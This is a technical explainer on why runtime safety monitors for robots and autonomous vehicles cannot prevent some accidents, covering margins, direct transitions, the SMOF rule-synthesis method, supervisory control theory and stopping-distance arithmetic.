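# Accidents that no safety monitor can prevent

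## Safety monitors and the accidents they cannot prevent

A safety monitor is a separate component that measures what an autonomous system is doing and intervenes when an accident seems imminent. The system may be a mobile robot, a self-driving car or an industrial arm. Its main component, the controller, plans, steers and grasps, while the monitor handles only safety. The pairing dates back to at least 1991, when Peter Klein described a "safety bag" for an electronic railway interlocking system. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for such devices, including safety kernels, safety managers and emergency layers.

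Builders add a monitor because they cannot fully verify the controller. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) attributes this to complex software and to surroundings too varied for testing to cover the situations the system will meet. A trained neural network is even harder to verify because it learns from examples, which leaves engineers without a well-defined specification to check it against. It can also produce a wrong output with high confidence. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) notes that some self-driving vehicles must meet accident rates too low for test driving to feasibly demonstrate.

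A monitor can be a short list of if-then rules, which engineers have a much better chance of verifying. Machin and colleagues also want it to be independent, with its own sensors, computation and means of acting, so that a fault in the controller does not disable the monitor too. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes such a monitor as the last barrier when other protections fail. But an independent monitor has fewer ways to observe and intervene than safety checks built into the controller.

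### One intervention, step by step

Machin and colleagues give the example of a robot for which harm becomes inevitable above 3 metres per second. The monitor applies the emergency brake once the speed passes 2 metres per second. A sensor measures the speed, the monitor compares the reading with the threshold and sends the brake command, and the brakes build up force until the robot stops accelerating.

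The robot may keep speeding up while the monitor senses, compares and brakes. If it can gain at most 2 metres per second every second, it needs at least half a second to go from 2 to 3 metres per second, and the whole sequence must finish within that time. A sensor that refreshes every 100 milliseconds, a comparison that takes 50 and brakes that need 200 take 350 milliseconds in the worst case, so the speed peaks at 2.7 metres per second. If the comparison is replaced with a large vision-language model that needs 350 milliseconds to interpret the scene, the total rises to 650 milliseconds and the speed reaches 3.3 metres per second. The monitor then fails even though it recognised the danger correctly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns of this trade-off, in which the time a diagnosis takes may cause the collision it should prevent.

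Masson calls the gap a margin. Engineers size it with a worst-case analysis of the machine's physics and the monitor's detection and reaction time.

### Safe, warning and failure states

A failure state is the accident itself. Machin and colleagues call it catastrophic and treat the damage as immediate and irreversible. In a warning state, the accident has not happened yet and the monitor has to act. In a safe state, the monitor leaves the controller alone. They require a design in which every path from a safe state to a failure state passes through a warning state, where an intervention can prevent the accident.

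In a direct transition, the system moves from a safe state to a failure state without passing through any warning state in which an intervention could work, so a safety monitor cannot prevent the accident.

Masson defines a state as a combination of the monitor's observations, so a monitor can label a situation safe when it is dangerous. In July 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler, causing a minor injury. The child had fallen to the ground and the robot could not detect him. A monitor that relied on the same sensors would have registered a safe state until the collision.

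Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues seem to have given the first clear account, in the literature on safety monitors, of accidents that a monitor cannot prevent. It appears in *Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne pour des systèmes autonomes*, a two-page workshop paper of May 2011. They start from a hazard analysis and check, for each safety condition, whether the monitor can observe the variables involved or whether designers could add sensors if it cannot. They then check whether the values of those variables leave room for a margin. If not, they ask whether the system could violate the condition briefly without harm, which would give a margin in time instead. If neither margin exists, the monitor has no rule for enforcing the condition. Designers must then use another device, such as an interlock, or revise the specification, the design or the use of the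 system. The group tried the procedure on a robotic walking aid for elderly patients and obtained more than thirty rules.

*Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems*, a follow-up from 2012, describes "critical transitions" to catastrophic states and when a margin on them exists. Machin and colleagues published the most compact version of the idea, the path condition, in 2014.

Their running example is a mobile robot that must not extend its arm beyond its base while it drives faster than some limit. Engineers can set a margin for speed by marking off a band just below the limit, but they can't set one for the arm, because the monitor receives only a yes or a no, with no reading for "nearly extended". The monitor can still prevent the hazard by braking when the arm is out and the speed nears the limit, and by locking the arm when it is in and the speed is near or above the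 limit. In 2011 the group had counted interlocks among the other devices that designers turn to when the monitor has no rule. By 2014 it treated a lock as one of the monitor's own interventions, so the monitor might now prevent a hazard that it previously could not.

The guarantee in this example assumes that the monitor's sensors are perfect, that its interventions work whenever their preconditions hold, and that a variable can move only into a neighbouring interval. The last assumption is physically sound for speed, but not for the distance to the nearest obstacle, where the reading can drop from twenty metres to two when something comes into view.

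Direct transitions from safety to catastrophe can be removed from a model by relabelling states, but this does not give the monitor a way to prevent the accident. Machin and colleagues mark any state one step from catastrophe as a warning state, so no safe state in their models borders on catastrophe. If no intervention works in the last state before the accident, their method has the designer look for an earlier state in which to act. Each step back reduces the system's freedom to do its job, which they call permissiveness. In the extreme case, a vehicle's emergency brakes are permanently on, making it safe but useless. Masson reports that, for one hazard on a factory robot, rules that could only brake were safe but not permissive enough, and a second intervention was needed to make them both.

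### Too fast, unseen or unstoppable

A monitor cannot prevent an accident if the time between the first measurable sign and the harm is shorter than the time it needs to sense, decide and act, and for the action to take effect. By contrast, *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) calls a cause of an accident "latent" while enough resources, such as time, remain to prevent the accident. As a design rule, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks engineers to write down the required response and its deadline for every condition they monitor.

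A monitor may also fail to prevent an accident because its sensors cannot detect the danger. The sensors then give the same readings before the accident as on an ordinary day, so a rule that intervened before the accident would also have to intervene on the ordinary day. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it a little for a moving vehicle. A laser measures distance and cannot distinguish the two, so a laser-only monitor must stop the car for everything. Camera images contain the information needed to distinguish them, but extracting it takes a neural network, so the monitor would depend on the same kind of component that the builders could not verify.

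A monitor may also detect an accident in time but have no useful way to intervene. The usual intervention for a robot is to shut it down. Masson cites 2010 work by Malm and colleagues, who found that most accidents between humans and robots involve a robot crushing a person against an object. Switching the robot off at that point leaves the person trapped and can make the injury worse.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest measurements of how much the available intervention matters. The researchers ran a learned robot controller on simulated manipulation tasks and saved the simulator's full state at short intervals. For 66 failed runs, they replayed the rest of the run several times from each saved moment. In some replays the controller carried on, and in others the robot first performed a fixed recovery manoeuvre: pause, in some cases lower and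 open the gripper, then retract. They counted a moment as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success at one half or more. Of the 66 failed runs, 14 contained a recoverable moment when the controller could only carry on, and 34 did when the manoeuvre was also available. Both counts used the same robot and the same failed runs, so only the available actions differed. The failures were tasks that ran out of time, so these figures are not accident rates, and under other test conditions the manoeuvre made recovery less likely.

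More than one obstacle can apply to the same machine. Masson studied a robot that measures airport runway lights at night. The hazard analysis found ten highly critical hazards, of which the monitor could address four. Preventing some of the others depended on operating rules, such as requiring the control tower to confirm first that nothing else will use the runway.

### Beyond every monitor, or only beyond the one installed

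The claim that no monitor could have prevented an accident applies only to monitors with the same sensors, actuators and delay. A sensor that covers a blind spot, stronger brakes or a shorter computing time may turn a direct transition into an ordinary warning.

A monitor missed an accident if a different rule for turning sensor readings into actions, with the same sensors, actuators and delay, would have prevented it while still letting the system do its job. If no such rule exists, no usable monitor with that hardware and delay could have prevented the accident. The rule must let the system do its job because a rule that always brakes would prevent almost any collision that the vehicle could cause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists wrong thresholds, service interruptions and operators overwhelmed by alerts as ways for monitoring to fail, and these normally count as misses.

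Published figures seldom make this distinction. Terrosi and colleagues record every crash that their simulated monitor fails to prevent as a transition from a safe state to an accident state, which is a wider category than the direct transition. They separate obstacles that the monitor did not detect from those it detected too late or to no effect, but this still does not identify the accidents that no monitor could prevent. A monitor may miss an obstacle because the sensor cannot see it or because the detection rule is badly written, and it may brake too late because of physical limits or because someone set the threshold too low.

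*Dual Stress* (2026) tested whether braking when a vehicle navigation monitor raises its alarm can prevent a collision. The researchers reran 85 simulated scenarios that had ended in a collision, this time with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The vehicle avoided the collision in 82 of them (96.5%). The researchers have not diagnosed the other three, so nobody knows whether an earlier alarm would have prevented those collisions too. They also have not yet run the comparison in which the vehicle brakes at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much the alarm's timing contributed to the result.

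### The accident floor

A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Let the system enter warning states at a rate *h* per hour, and assume that each entry would end in an accident if the monitor did nothing. Let *c* be the probability that the monitor rescues the system from a warning state. A share 1 − *c* of the entries then still ends in an accident, which gives *h*(1 − *c*) accidents per hour. Direct transitions happen at a rate *d* per hour and the monitor prevents none of them. The two routes add up:

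accident rate = *d* + *h*(1 − *c*)

For example, a system might enter a warning state once every thousand hours (*h* = 10⁻³) and make a direct transition once every million hours (*d* = 10⁻⁶).

| Rescue probability *c* | Accidents from warning states, per hour | Accidents from direct transitions, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.999 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
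| 0.9999 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

Raising *c* from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the accident rate by a factor of five and a half. The next tenfold cut in missed rescues reduces the rate by less than half. After that, a perfect monitor would remove only another 9% of the remaining rate. The rate at *c* = 1 is the accident floor, *d*. Better rules for the monitor cannot lower it; that requires a change to the sensors, the actuators, the delay or the system itself.

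The floor also caps coverage. Terrosi and colleagues define coverage as the number of crashes the monitor avoids, divided by the number the controller would cause without it. In the notation above, that is *hc*/(*h* + *d*), which cannot exceed *h*/(*h* + *d*), here about 0.999. The cap is lower if many warnings would not have led to an accident even without the monitor. If only one entry in ten would have, the cap drops to about 0.99.

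*d* is also by far the hardest of these numbers to measure. A test fleet that encounters a warning state every thousand hours soon has enough data to estimate *c*. A direct transition occurs once in a million hours, which is 114 years of continuous running for a single machine. To show with 95% confidence that *d* is below 10⁻⁶, testers would need roughly three million hours without one. None of these numbers depends on the monitor alone. Terrosi and colleagues found that coverage changed as they trained the controller further.

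The formula so far assumes a monitor that never does harm. A real one raises false alarms, and Terrosi and colleagues point out that hard braking can get a car hit from behind, which they describe as a frequent event in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. If false alarms occur at a rate *f* per hour and each causes an accident with probability *g*, the full expression becomes

accident rate = *d* + *h*(1 − *c*) + *fg*

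If a monitor raises one false alarm per hundred hours and one in ten thousand of those alarms causes a crash, false alarms add 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, which doubles the floor in the example. A more sensitive trigger raises *c* and may turn some direct transitions into warnings that the monitor can handle, but it also raises *f*.

False alarms waste time even when nobody gets hurt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this effect for a robot that restarts its task after every alarm. Even if the detector recognised every failure immediately, unnecessary restarts took more time than the detector saved once false alarms affected more than 2.0 to 3.3% of the runs that would have succeeded.

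## A factory robot for which no safe monitoring rule existed

Engineers can look for direct transitions before they build a robot. SMOF (Safety MOnitoring Framework), a method from the LAAS-CNRS research laboratory in Toulouse, automates part of this search. The engineers list what the monitor can measure and which interventions it has, and SMOF searches for rules that keep the robot out of every failure state. Sometimes it finds none, as with a mobile robot from the German manufacturer Kuka. The robot's monitor could stop the arm from turning but not the gripper from closing.

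LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* gives the limited choice of interventions as one reason for developing SMOF. Besides a permanent shutdown, SMOF handles temporary interventions, which the monitor switches on and off as the situation changes.

### How SMOF searches for rules

The work starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers draw diagrams of the robot's tasks and go through every step with a list of guide words such as "no" or "other than". They might ask what happens if the operator loads a map other than the right one. They then turn each hazard that the monitor might handle into a safety invariant, which is a condition on measurable quantities that must always hold, such as "the speed stays below the limit". Any state that breaks the invariant is a failure state.

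Next they look for margins, using the conditions set out in *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems*. The paper also proposes an alternative for cases with no margin. In the earlier example of a robot with an extending arm, the robot's speed had a margin, which was the band just below the speed limit, but the arm's position had none.

After this step each variable has only a few possible values, and a state is one combination of them. Three speed ranges and two arm positions, for example, give six states. The model at first allows the robot to move from any state to any other. The engineers then delete the moves that are physically impossible, such as a jump from low speed to excessive speed without passing through the range between them. They keep every other move and assume nothing about how the controller behaves, which suits a controller that nobody has been able to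 verify.

An intervention removes further moves. Braking removes those that lead to a higher speed, and locking the arm removes those that extend it. Some interventions work only under certain conditions. Masson models a brake that is reliable only if the speed has just entered the band, because a robot that has been in the band for a while may be travelling barely below the limit, where it is too late to brake.

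SMOF marks every state that is one move away from failure as a warning state. It tries out combinations of interventions in those states and checks each combination with NuSMV, a program that examines every possible path through a model. The rules must pass two tests:

- **Safety:** no path leads from the starting state to a failure state.
- **Permissiveness:** from any state the robot can reach, it can still get to every state that is not a failure.

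In temporal logic, the safety test is AG ¬*cata*, where *cata* stands for failure, A means "on every path" and G means "at every moment". The permissiveness test is AG EF *s* for each non-failure state *s*, where E means "on some path" and F means "eventually". Engineers can also choose a weaker test, EF *s*, which requires only that the robot can reach each of these states from its initial state, so an intervention may leave the robot stuck.

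Without any rules, a model usually passes the permissiveness test and fails the safety test. Every intervention removes some dangerous moves and often some harmless ones too. LAAS-CNRS reports that when SMOF finds no solution, the reason is often that the permissiveness test is too strict. The Kuka gripper was a harder case, because SMOF could not find a safe set of rules even without considering permissiveness.

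### A gripper that could close on a tilted box

The Kuka robot has an arm on a mobile platform and carries boxes of parts around a factory where people also work. Its hazard analysis produced 13 safety invariants, of which the monitor could handle seven. One invariant was that the robot must not tilt an open-topped box it is holding beyond a certain angle, α₀, because parts may fall out. Masson retells the case from earlier work by Mathilde Machin and explains the failure.

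The monitor detected whether the gripper's angle was low, close to α₀, or beyond it, and whether the gripper was open, closed and empty, or closed on a box. It could intervene only by braking the arm's rotation.

Braking works if the robot picks up a box and then tilts it. The monitor brakes when the angle enters the margin, so the box never reaches α₀. But the robot can also turn its empty gripper past α₀, which is harmless, and then close the gripper on a box. The robot is then holding a box at a forbidden angle. The arm may already have stopped turning, so braking cannot prevent this, and SMOF returned no solution.

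The engineers first tried weakening the requirement. Their industrial partner said that parts falling in the storage area were not very dangerous because they would fall from a low height, so the new invariant forbade tilted boxes only outside that area. Picking up a box at a bad angle in storage no longer violated the invariant, and the monitor had time to act before the robot carried the box out. The system must still be able to level the box or stop the platform at the edge of the area, and the change does not help a robot that picks up boxes elsewhere. Masson considers this kind of remedy undesirable because it lowers the safety of the whole system.

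The second remedy was a new intervention that locks the gripper so it cannot close. With this addition, SMOF found exactly one solution, which was to stop the arm from rotating while it holds a box and to lock the gripper while the arm is tilted. The original requirement did not have to change. Masson warns that new interventions can be expensive, since engineers may have to add an actuator, make an existing one more reliable or write new software to a high standard. Still, the monitor did not need a better sensor or a faster computer.

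### The gripper as four states

A simpler drawing leaves out the margin and shows only whether the gripper is tilted beyond α₀ and whether it holds a box.

```
 level, no box   ---- grip ---->   level, box held
       |                                 |
      tilt                              tilt
       |                                 |
       v                                 v
 tilted, no box  ---- grip ---->   tilted, box held

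(FAILURE)
```

The robot can also move against the arrows by levelling the gripper or letting go of the box. Two arrows lead into the failure state. The brake can block the "tilt" arrow on the right, but only a gripper lock can block the "grip" arrow at the bottom.

This is a small instance of a general result in control theory. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham studied machines whose behaviour is a sequence of events. A supervisor watches the events and can forbid those the theory calls controllable, but not the uncontrollable ones.

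Let *L* be the set of all event sequences the machine can physically produce. Let *K* be the set of sequences that the designers permit, including the beginnings of those sequences, and let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor that sees every event can hold the machine to exactly the behaviour in *K* if and only if

*K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

The left-hand side contains every sequence that the machine can physically produce by following a permitted sequence with one uncontrollable event. All of these longer sequences must be permitted too. If any of them is not, the machine can leave the permitted behaviour through an event that the supervisor cannot block.

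For the Kuka robot, *K* contains every sequence that avoids the failure state. When the monitor has only a brake, "grip" is uncontrollable. The sequence "tilt" is permitted, but "grip" can follow it and "tilt, grip" is forbidden, so the condition fails. Adding the gripper lock makes "grip" controllable, so the condition holds.

Ramadge and Wonham's theory also covers what a supervisor can achieve when the condition fails. On a small diagram the answer can be worked out by hand:

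1. Cross out the failure state.
2. Cross out every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a state already crossed out.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

If the starting state is not crossed out, the supervisor can keep the machine safe by blocking every controllable event that leads into a crossed-out state. When the only control is a brake, the procedure crosses out "tilted, no box" and then stops. The two level states remain, and the brake can block both ways out of them. The Kuka robot therefore does have a safe rule, which is never to let the gripper tilt, whether or not it holds a box.

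SMOF probably missed this rule because it intervenes only in states one move away from failure. In Machin and colleagues' model, a gripper has to open before it can close on a box. An arm that turns with its gripper closed and empty is therefore more than one move from failure, so SMOF would not brake it. The arm could tilt, open the gripper and close it on a box. A rule that acted earlier would have been safe, but it would have prevented the arm from ever tilting its gripper, even for a harmless task. No rule was both safe and fully permissive until the engineers gave the robot the lock.

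Machin and colleagues, who took inspiration from supervisory control, note that its classical method directly returns the supervisor that restricts the machine least but does not let the user prefer one state to another. Their own method allows such preferences, which helps when some of a robot's abilities matter more than others.

The theory assumes that blocking an event takes effect instantly, and Machin and colleagues require locks to take effect instantly too. On a real machine, an event is controllable only if the monitor can stop it in time.

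### What a monitor can enforce on a program

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) reaches a similar result in computer science. It considers a monitor that watches a program run and halts it just before it takes a forbidden step. The paper shows that such a monitor can enforce only policies that are violated at a definite point, after which nothing the program does can repair the violation. The monitor can enforce "Never send a message after reading a secret file", but not "Every request eventually receives a reply", because a reply could always still come, so there is no point at which the monitor should halt the program.

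Schneider's analysis assumes that the monitor can prevent any step by halting the program. This is reasonable for many programs, but some events continue even after the program is halted. David Basin, Vincent Jugé, Felix Klaedtke and Eugen Zălinescu dropped the assumption in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013). They separated actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and worked out which policies remain enforceable.

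A monitor can observe the passing of time but cannot prevent it. Suppose a policy requires a reply to every request within three seconds. The policy meets Schneider's condition because a violation occurs at a definite point, when the three seconds run out. But the monitor cannot delay that moment, and halting the program only guarantees that no reply arrives. A policy is enforceable only if the monitor can prevent the step that makes a violation final.

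This is close to Ramadge and Wonham's condition, with "only observable" in place of "uncontrollable". The Kuka gripper closing on a box is only observable to a monitor that has just a brake, because the monitor can detect the event but cannot prevent it.

Masson notes that security monitors for software can delay events or insert new ones to repair a sequence, as well as halt the program. For robots, Masson prefers monitors that keep measured quantities out of dangerous combinations, because a robot reacts continuously to its surroundings and correcting a list of events suits it less well.

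### An airport robot that had to work close to obstacles

The French company Sterela was developing a robot to measure the brightness of runway lights, a monthly job that people do late at night. The robot is a four-wheeled vehicle with a light sensor on a support that extends to one side. The sensor passes 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second. As mentioned earlier, this robot's monitor could address four of ten highly critical hazards. Masson and colleagues described the project in 2017 in *Synthesis of safety rules for active monitoring*, and Masson's thesis covers it in detail.

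The engineers identified those ten hazards by examining 1,623 possible deviations from the robot's normal tasks. The four hazards assigned to the monitor were excessive speed, a collision, entry into a prohibited zone and a robot that nobody could clear from the runway in an emergency. Operating rules had to cover five others, including a low battery and a fall during loading. The last hazard, debris dropping onto the runway, depended on the robot's mechanical structure.

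The first plan for emergency landings was for the robot to drive itself off the runway. Engineers would have had to certify its navigation, battery, sensors and motors together, which they considered unrealistic, so they decided that the operator would fetch the robot instead. The operator works from the end of the runway and cannot see the robot in the dark, so the robot has to report its position. The monitor now needs only one simple rule, which is to stop the robot as soon as it loses communication.

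A full stop was also the only intervention available for prohibited zones. A robot that stops at the edge of a zone stays there until somebody moves it to an authorised area and restarts it. SMOF found no solution under the strict permissiveness test because the robot could not return to its other states by itself, so the engineers had to use the weaker test.

Collisions were the hardest of the four. The robot's two original laser sensors sat low on the platform and could detect an obstacle but not its height, so the monitor could not distinguish a lamp, which can pass under the light sensor, from a person, who cannot. It would have had to keep every obstacle away from the light sensor, including the lamps that the robot was there to measure. The engineers added a third laser on the support, above the height of the lamps, so that the monitor could identify an obstacle as low if the lower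 laser detected it and the upper one did not.

Control theory has a condition for this problem as well. In *On Observability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1988), Feng Lin and Murray Wonham showed that a supervisor with limited sensors must also be able to tell apart any two histories that require different decisions. Otherwise, it cannot determine when to block an event, even if it is able to block it.

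Even with the third laser, a full stop was not enough as the only intervention. Stopping whenever anything came close was safe, but it prevented the robot from measuring any lamps. If the monitor let the robot approach the lamps, one could be closer than the braking distance, and stopping would come too late to prevent a collision. The robot had to do its normal work in warning states, a situation the group had not met in earlier case studies.

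After several rounds of discussion, the engineers found a second intervention that would work and that Sterela could build reliably. It restricts the robot's turns towards the side where the lamps are, so the robot can drive past a lamp but cannot steer into it. In the final rules, the monitor stops the robot when a tall obstacle comes close and restricts its turns when a low one does. Sometimes it has to do both at once, for example when a person is on one side and a lamp is ahead on the other.

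These rules work only if low obstacles on the runway stay still, because restricting the robot's turns does not prevent a collision with an object that moves towards it. They also depend on vehicles staying off the runway while the robot works, as an operating rule requires, because the engineers calculated the full-stop distance for people moving at around 5 kilometres per hour.

SMOF could handle the first model, which treated an obstacle as a single point and had 16 warning states. A more realistic version, with several obstacles of different sizes, had 94. SMOF's thorough search did not finish in a realistic time, and its faster search ended after four minutes without a solution. The engineers then wrote the final rules by hand, based on the simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that they were safe and permissive. The faster search can skip valid solutions, so its failure did not prove that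 none existed. Only a thorough search that runs to the end can show that no rule works, and only for that model and those interventions.

### Are direct transitions only bad labels?

A sceptic could say that the whole problem comes from careless naming. A state one move away from failure is obviously dangerous, and nobody should have called it safe. If the engineers rename it a warning state, no safe state can lead directly to failure.

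SMOF does this renaming automatically. In the four-state diagram, it would mark "tilted, no box" as a warning state, and the monitor would detect every time the robot entered it. But the monitor's only intervention would still be the brake, which does not work here, so the transition would still be direct.

Renaming can still help, because it prompts the designer to look for an earlier state in which to act, as Machin and colleagues do when no intervention works in the last state. For the Kuka gripper, this search leads to the ban on tilting. The ban removes the direct transition because the robot never reaches the state where that transition starts.

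A ban on tilting makes the monitor less permissive, and how much that matters depends on the robot's job. It doesn't matter if the arm only ever needs to carry boxes upright. Masson makes this point about another hazard on the same robot, the extended arm. Rules that could only brake kept the platform below the speed limit even when the arm was folded, but a robot that carries objects around a factory may never need to go faster. Masson therefore developed a way for engineers to specify the functions a robot needs, so that SMOF preserves those and can give up the rest. A monitor may then be able to prevent an accident in a robot with a narrow job, even if no usable monitor could prevent the same accident in a robot that has to do more.

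In other cases, intervening earlier does not help. Machin and colleagues describe a robot that may carry boxes on its base. The boxes can slide off if the robot drives too fast, so it must stay below a speed V₁ whenever one is on the base. The monitor can detect a box and can brake, but it cannot stop a box from arriving. If one lands on the base while the robot is going faster than V₁, the robot immediately enters a failure state. Because a box could arrive at any moment, the only safe rule is to stay below V₁ all the time, even with an empty base. Machin and colleagues found this rule unacceptable.

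A system may also have no safe states. Suppose somebody could push the Kuka arm past α₀ by hand and the brake was too weak to resist. Both "tilt" and "grip" would then be uncontrollable. The crossing-out procedure first removes "tilted, no box" and "level, box held", because each is one uncontrollable event away from failure. The second pass removes "level, no box", because either event leads from there to a crossed-out state, and no states remain. Even if the engineers called every state a warning state, the monitor would have no rule that guarantees safety in any of them.

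Machin and colleagues did find safe rules for the boxes on the base, by assuming that only the robot's own arm would put them there and letting the monitor observe the gripper. When the gripper holds a box, one may soon arrive on the base, so the monitor can slow the robot down in time. SMOF found 32 sets of rules, one of which used only the brake. All 32 depend on the assumption about the arm. As Machin and colleagues acknowledge, the rules do not cover a worker who ignores the regulations and puts a box on the robot by hand. If the robot is moving faster than V₁ at the time, that is still a direct transition, and it adds to the accident floor even though the model no longer contains it.

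## A pedestrian who appears inside the stopping distance

A car on a city street has the same weakness as the robot that must not be driving fast when a box lands on its base. The car has an accident if somebody steps into its path within its stopping distance, even when its sensors, brakes and monitor all work perfectly. The outcome depends largely on how fast the car was going before the person could be detected.

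### Stopping distance and impact speed

A car covers some ground at full speed before its brakes take hold, and then slows to a halt. If *v* is its speed, *t* the delay and *a* the rate at which it loses speed, then

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car travels 6.9 metres during a half-second delay. Braking at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, takes another 13.8 metres, so the car needs 20.7 metres to stop.

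Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead and stays in the car's path. After the delay the car has only 5.1 metres left for braking. If *D* is the distance at which the person appears, the speed at impact is given by

(impact speed)² = *v*² − 2*a*(*D* − *vt*)

and comes to about 40 km/h. A monitor with no delay would have the full 12 metres for braking, but the car would still hit the pedestrian at about 18 km/h.

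| Speed before braking | Stopping distance with 0.5 s delay | Impact speed, person at 12 m, 0.5 s delay | Impact speed, person at 12 m, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 35 km/h | 11.6 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | 21 km/h | stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | 40 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 28.2 m | 54 km/h | 38 km/h |

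At 50 km/h, the monitor can stop the car in time if a person appears more than 20.7 metres ahead. Between 13.8 and 20.7 metres, its half-second delay makes it too slow, though a faster monitor could prevent the collision. With these brakes, no monitor can prevent a collision if the person appears closer than 13.8 metres. The pedestrian at 12 metres is only just inside that distance. A monitor with no delay would have stopped the car if it had detected her 0.13 seconds sooner, and the one with the half-second delay would have had to detect her 0.63 seconds sooner. A roadside camera with a view behind the van could provide that extra time.

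The controller could have avoided the collision without an extra sensor by setting a lower speed a few seconds earlier. A car already travelling at just under 36 km/h would have stopped within the 12 metres, even with the half-second delay. The monitor could not prevent the accident in the last second. Engineers could give it a rule that slows the car beside parked vans, but it would then have to intervene on almost every city street, whether or not anyone was behind the vans.

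Braking helps even when it cannot prevent the collision. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car that slows from 50 to 40 km/h before impact loses a little over a third of its energy, and one that slows to 18 km/h loses 87%. Coverage and the accident floor ignore severity, so a collision at 18 km/h counts the same as one at 50 km/h.

Steering may also prevent the collision. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of emergencies at a T-junction, varying the car's speed, the time left before the collision and the grip of the road. Evasive steering avoided 81% of the collisions. The mean impact speed was 9.0 km/h with evasive steering and 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. Arab and colleagues grade accidents by severity and have the car reduce the damage when it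 cannot avoid a collision, which suits this problem better than a single failure state. But they assume that the car's sensors can identify every hazard. That assumption fails for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and by the time she appears there may be no free space to steer into.

### Inevitable collision states

In 2003 the roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced the term "inevitable collision state" for a state in which every manoeuvre open to a robot eventually leads to a collision. The state includes the robot's speed as well as its position. With no room to swerve, a car 12 metres from a pedestrian may be in such a state at 50 km/h but have ample room to stop at 30 km/h.

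The definition considers all obstacles together. A car might avoid a pedestrian by swerving into the oncoming lane, and avoid an oncoming lorry by staying out of that lane. If both are there, neither manoeuvre prevents a collision, even though checking each obstacle separately would have found an escape. No computer can try every possible manoeuvre, so a program tests a few, such as full braking and a swerve to each side. If one of them avoids every obstacle, the state is safe. Otherwise, the program treats a collision as inevitable, which is cautious because an untested manoeuvre might have worked.

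Fraichard later proposed three criteria for judging whether a navigation method is safe. The method must account for the robot's dynamics, account for how the surroundings will move, and check for collisions without a time limit. Many methods that steer around obstacles as they appear don't meet all three. A robot that checks for collisions only two seconds ahead can enter a state from which a collision three seconds later is certain.

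The car at 50 km/h can enter an inevitable collision state while its monitor still detects an empty road, and by the time the pedestrian comes into view, it is too late to avoid the collision. A collision also becomes unavoidable at a greater distance for a monitor than for an ideal driver, because the monitor can use only its own interventions and needs time to start them.

Researchers were already working out conditions for guaranteed safety in the 1990s. *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (1994), by John Reif and Micha Sharir, analyses the "asteroid avoidance problem", in which a robot has to find a way between obstacles whose movements are known in advance. In *Guaranteeing Safety in Spatially Situated Agents* (1996), Kohout, Hendler and Musliner looked for conditions under which the robot is certain to survive. They found necessary and sufficient conditions for the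 simple version of the problem most common in the literature, and sufficient conditions for a more realistic version. The conditions relate the number, size and speed of the obstacles to the robot's top speed.

The case of a single asteroid shows how such a relationship arises. Suppose the asteroid is a disc of radius *r* moving at speed *w* straight towards a very small robot. The robot can set off in any direction at once, but its top speed *u* is lower than *w*. It can escape only if the centre of the asteroid is at least *rw*/*u* away. If the asteroid has a radius of 2 metres and moves at 10 metres per second, and the robot's top speed is 4 metres per second, that distance is 5 metres. If the robot takes half a second to react, the asteroid covers another 5 metres and the required distance doubles. The robot must have this distance before the asteroid threatens it, so the guarantee depends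 on how far the robot can see and how fast the builders let things move around it.

Traffic lights can create a similar problem, known as the dilemma zone. A car is in this zone if, when the light turns amber, it is too close to stop safely and too far away to get through before red. At 70 km/h, with a half-second delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s², a car needs 73 metres to stop, but it travels only 58 metres during a three-second amber. If it is 65 metres from the line when the light changes, it can neither stop at the line nor reach it in time. Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, built a monitor for this situation. In simulation it reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds, and the car broke no traffic-light rules at 30, 50 or 70 km/h. A faster monitor would help very little, since a car at 70 km/h travels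 only 1.3 metres in 65 milliseconds. Harder braking or a lower approach speed would eliminate the dilemma zone in the example, and so would a fourth second of amber, which the traffic authority could add.

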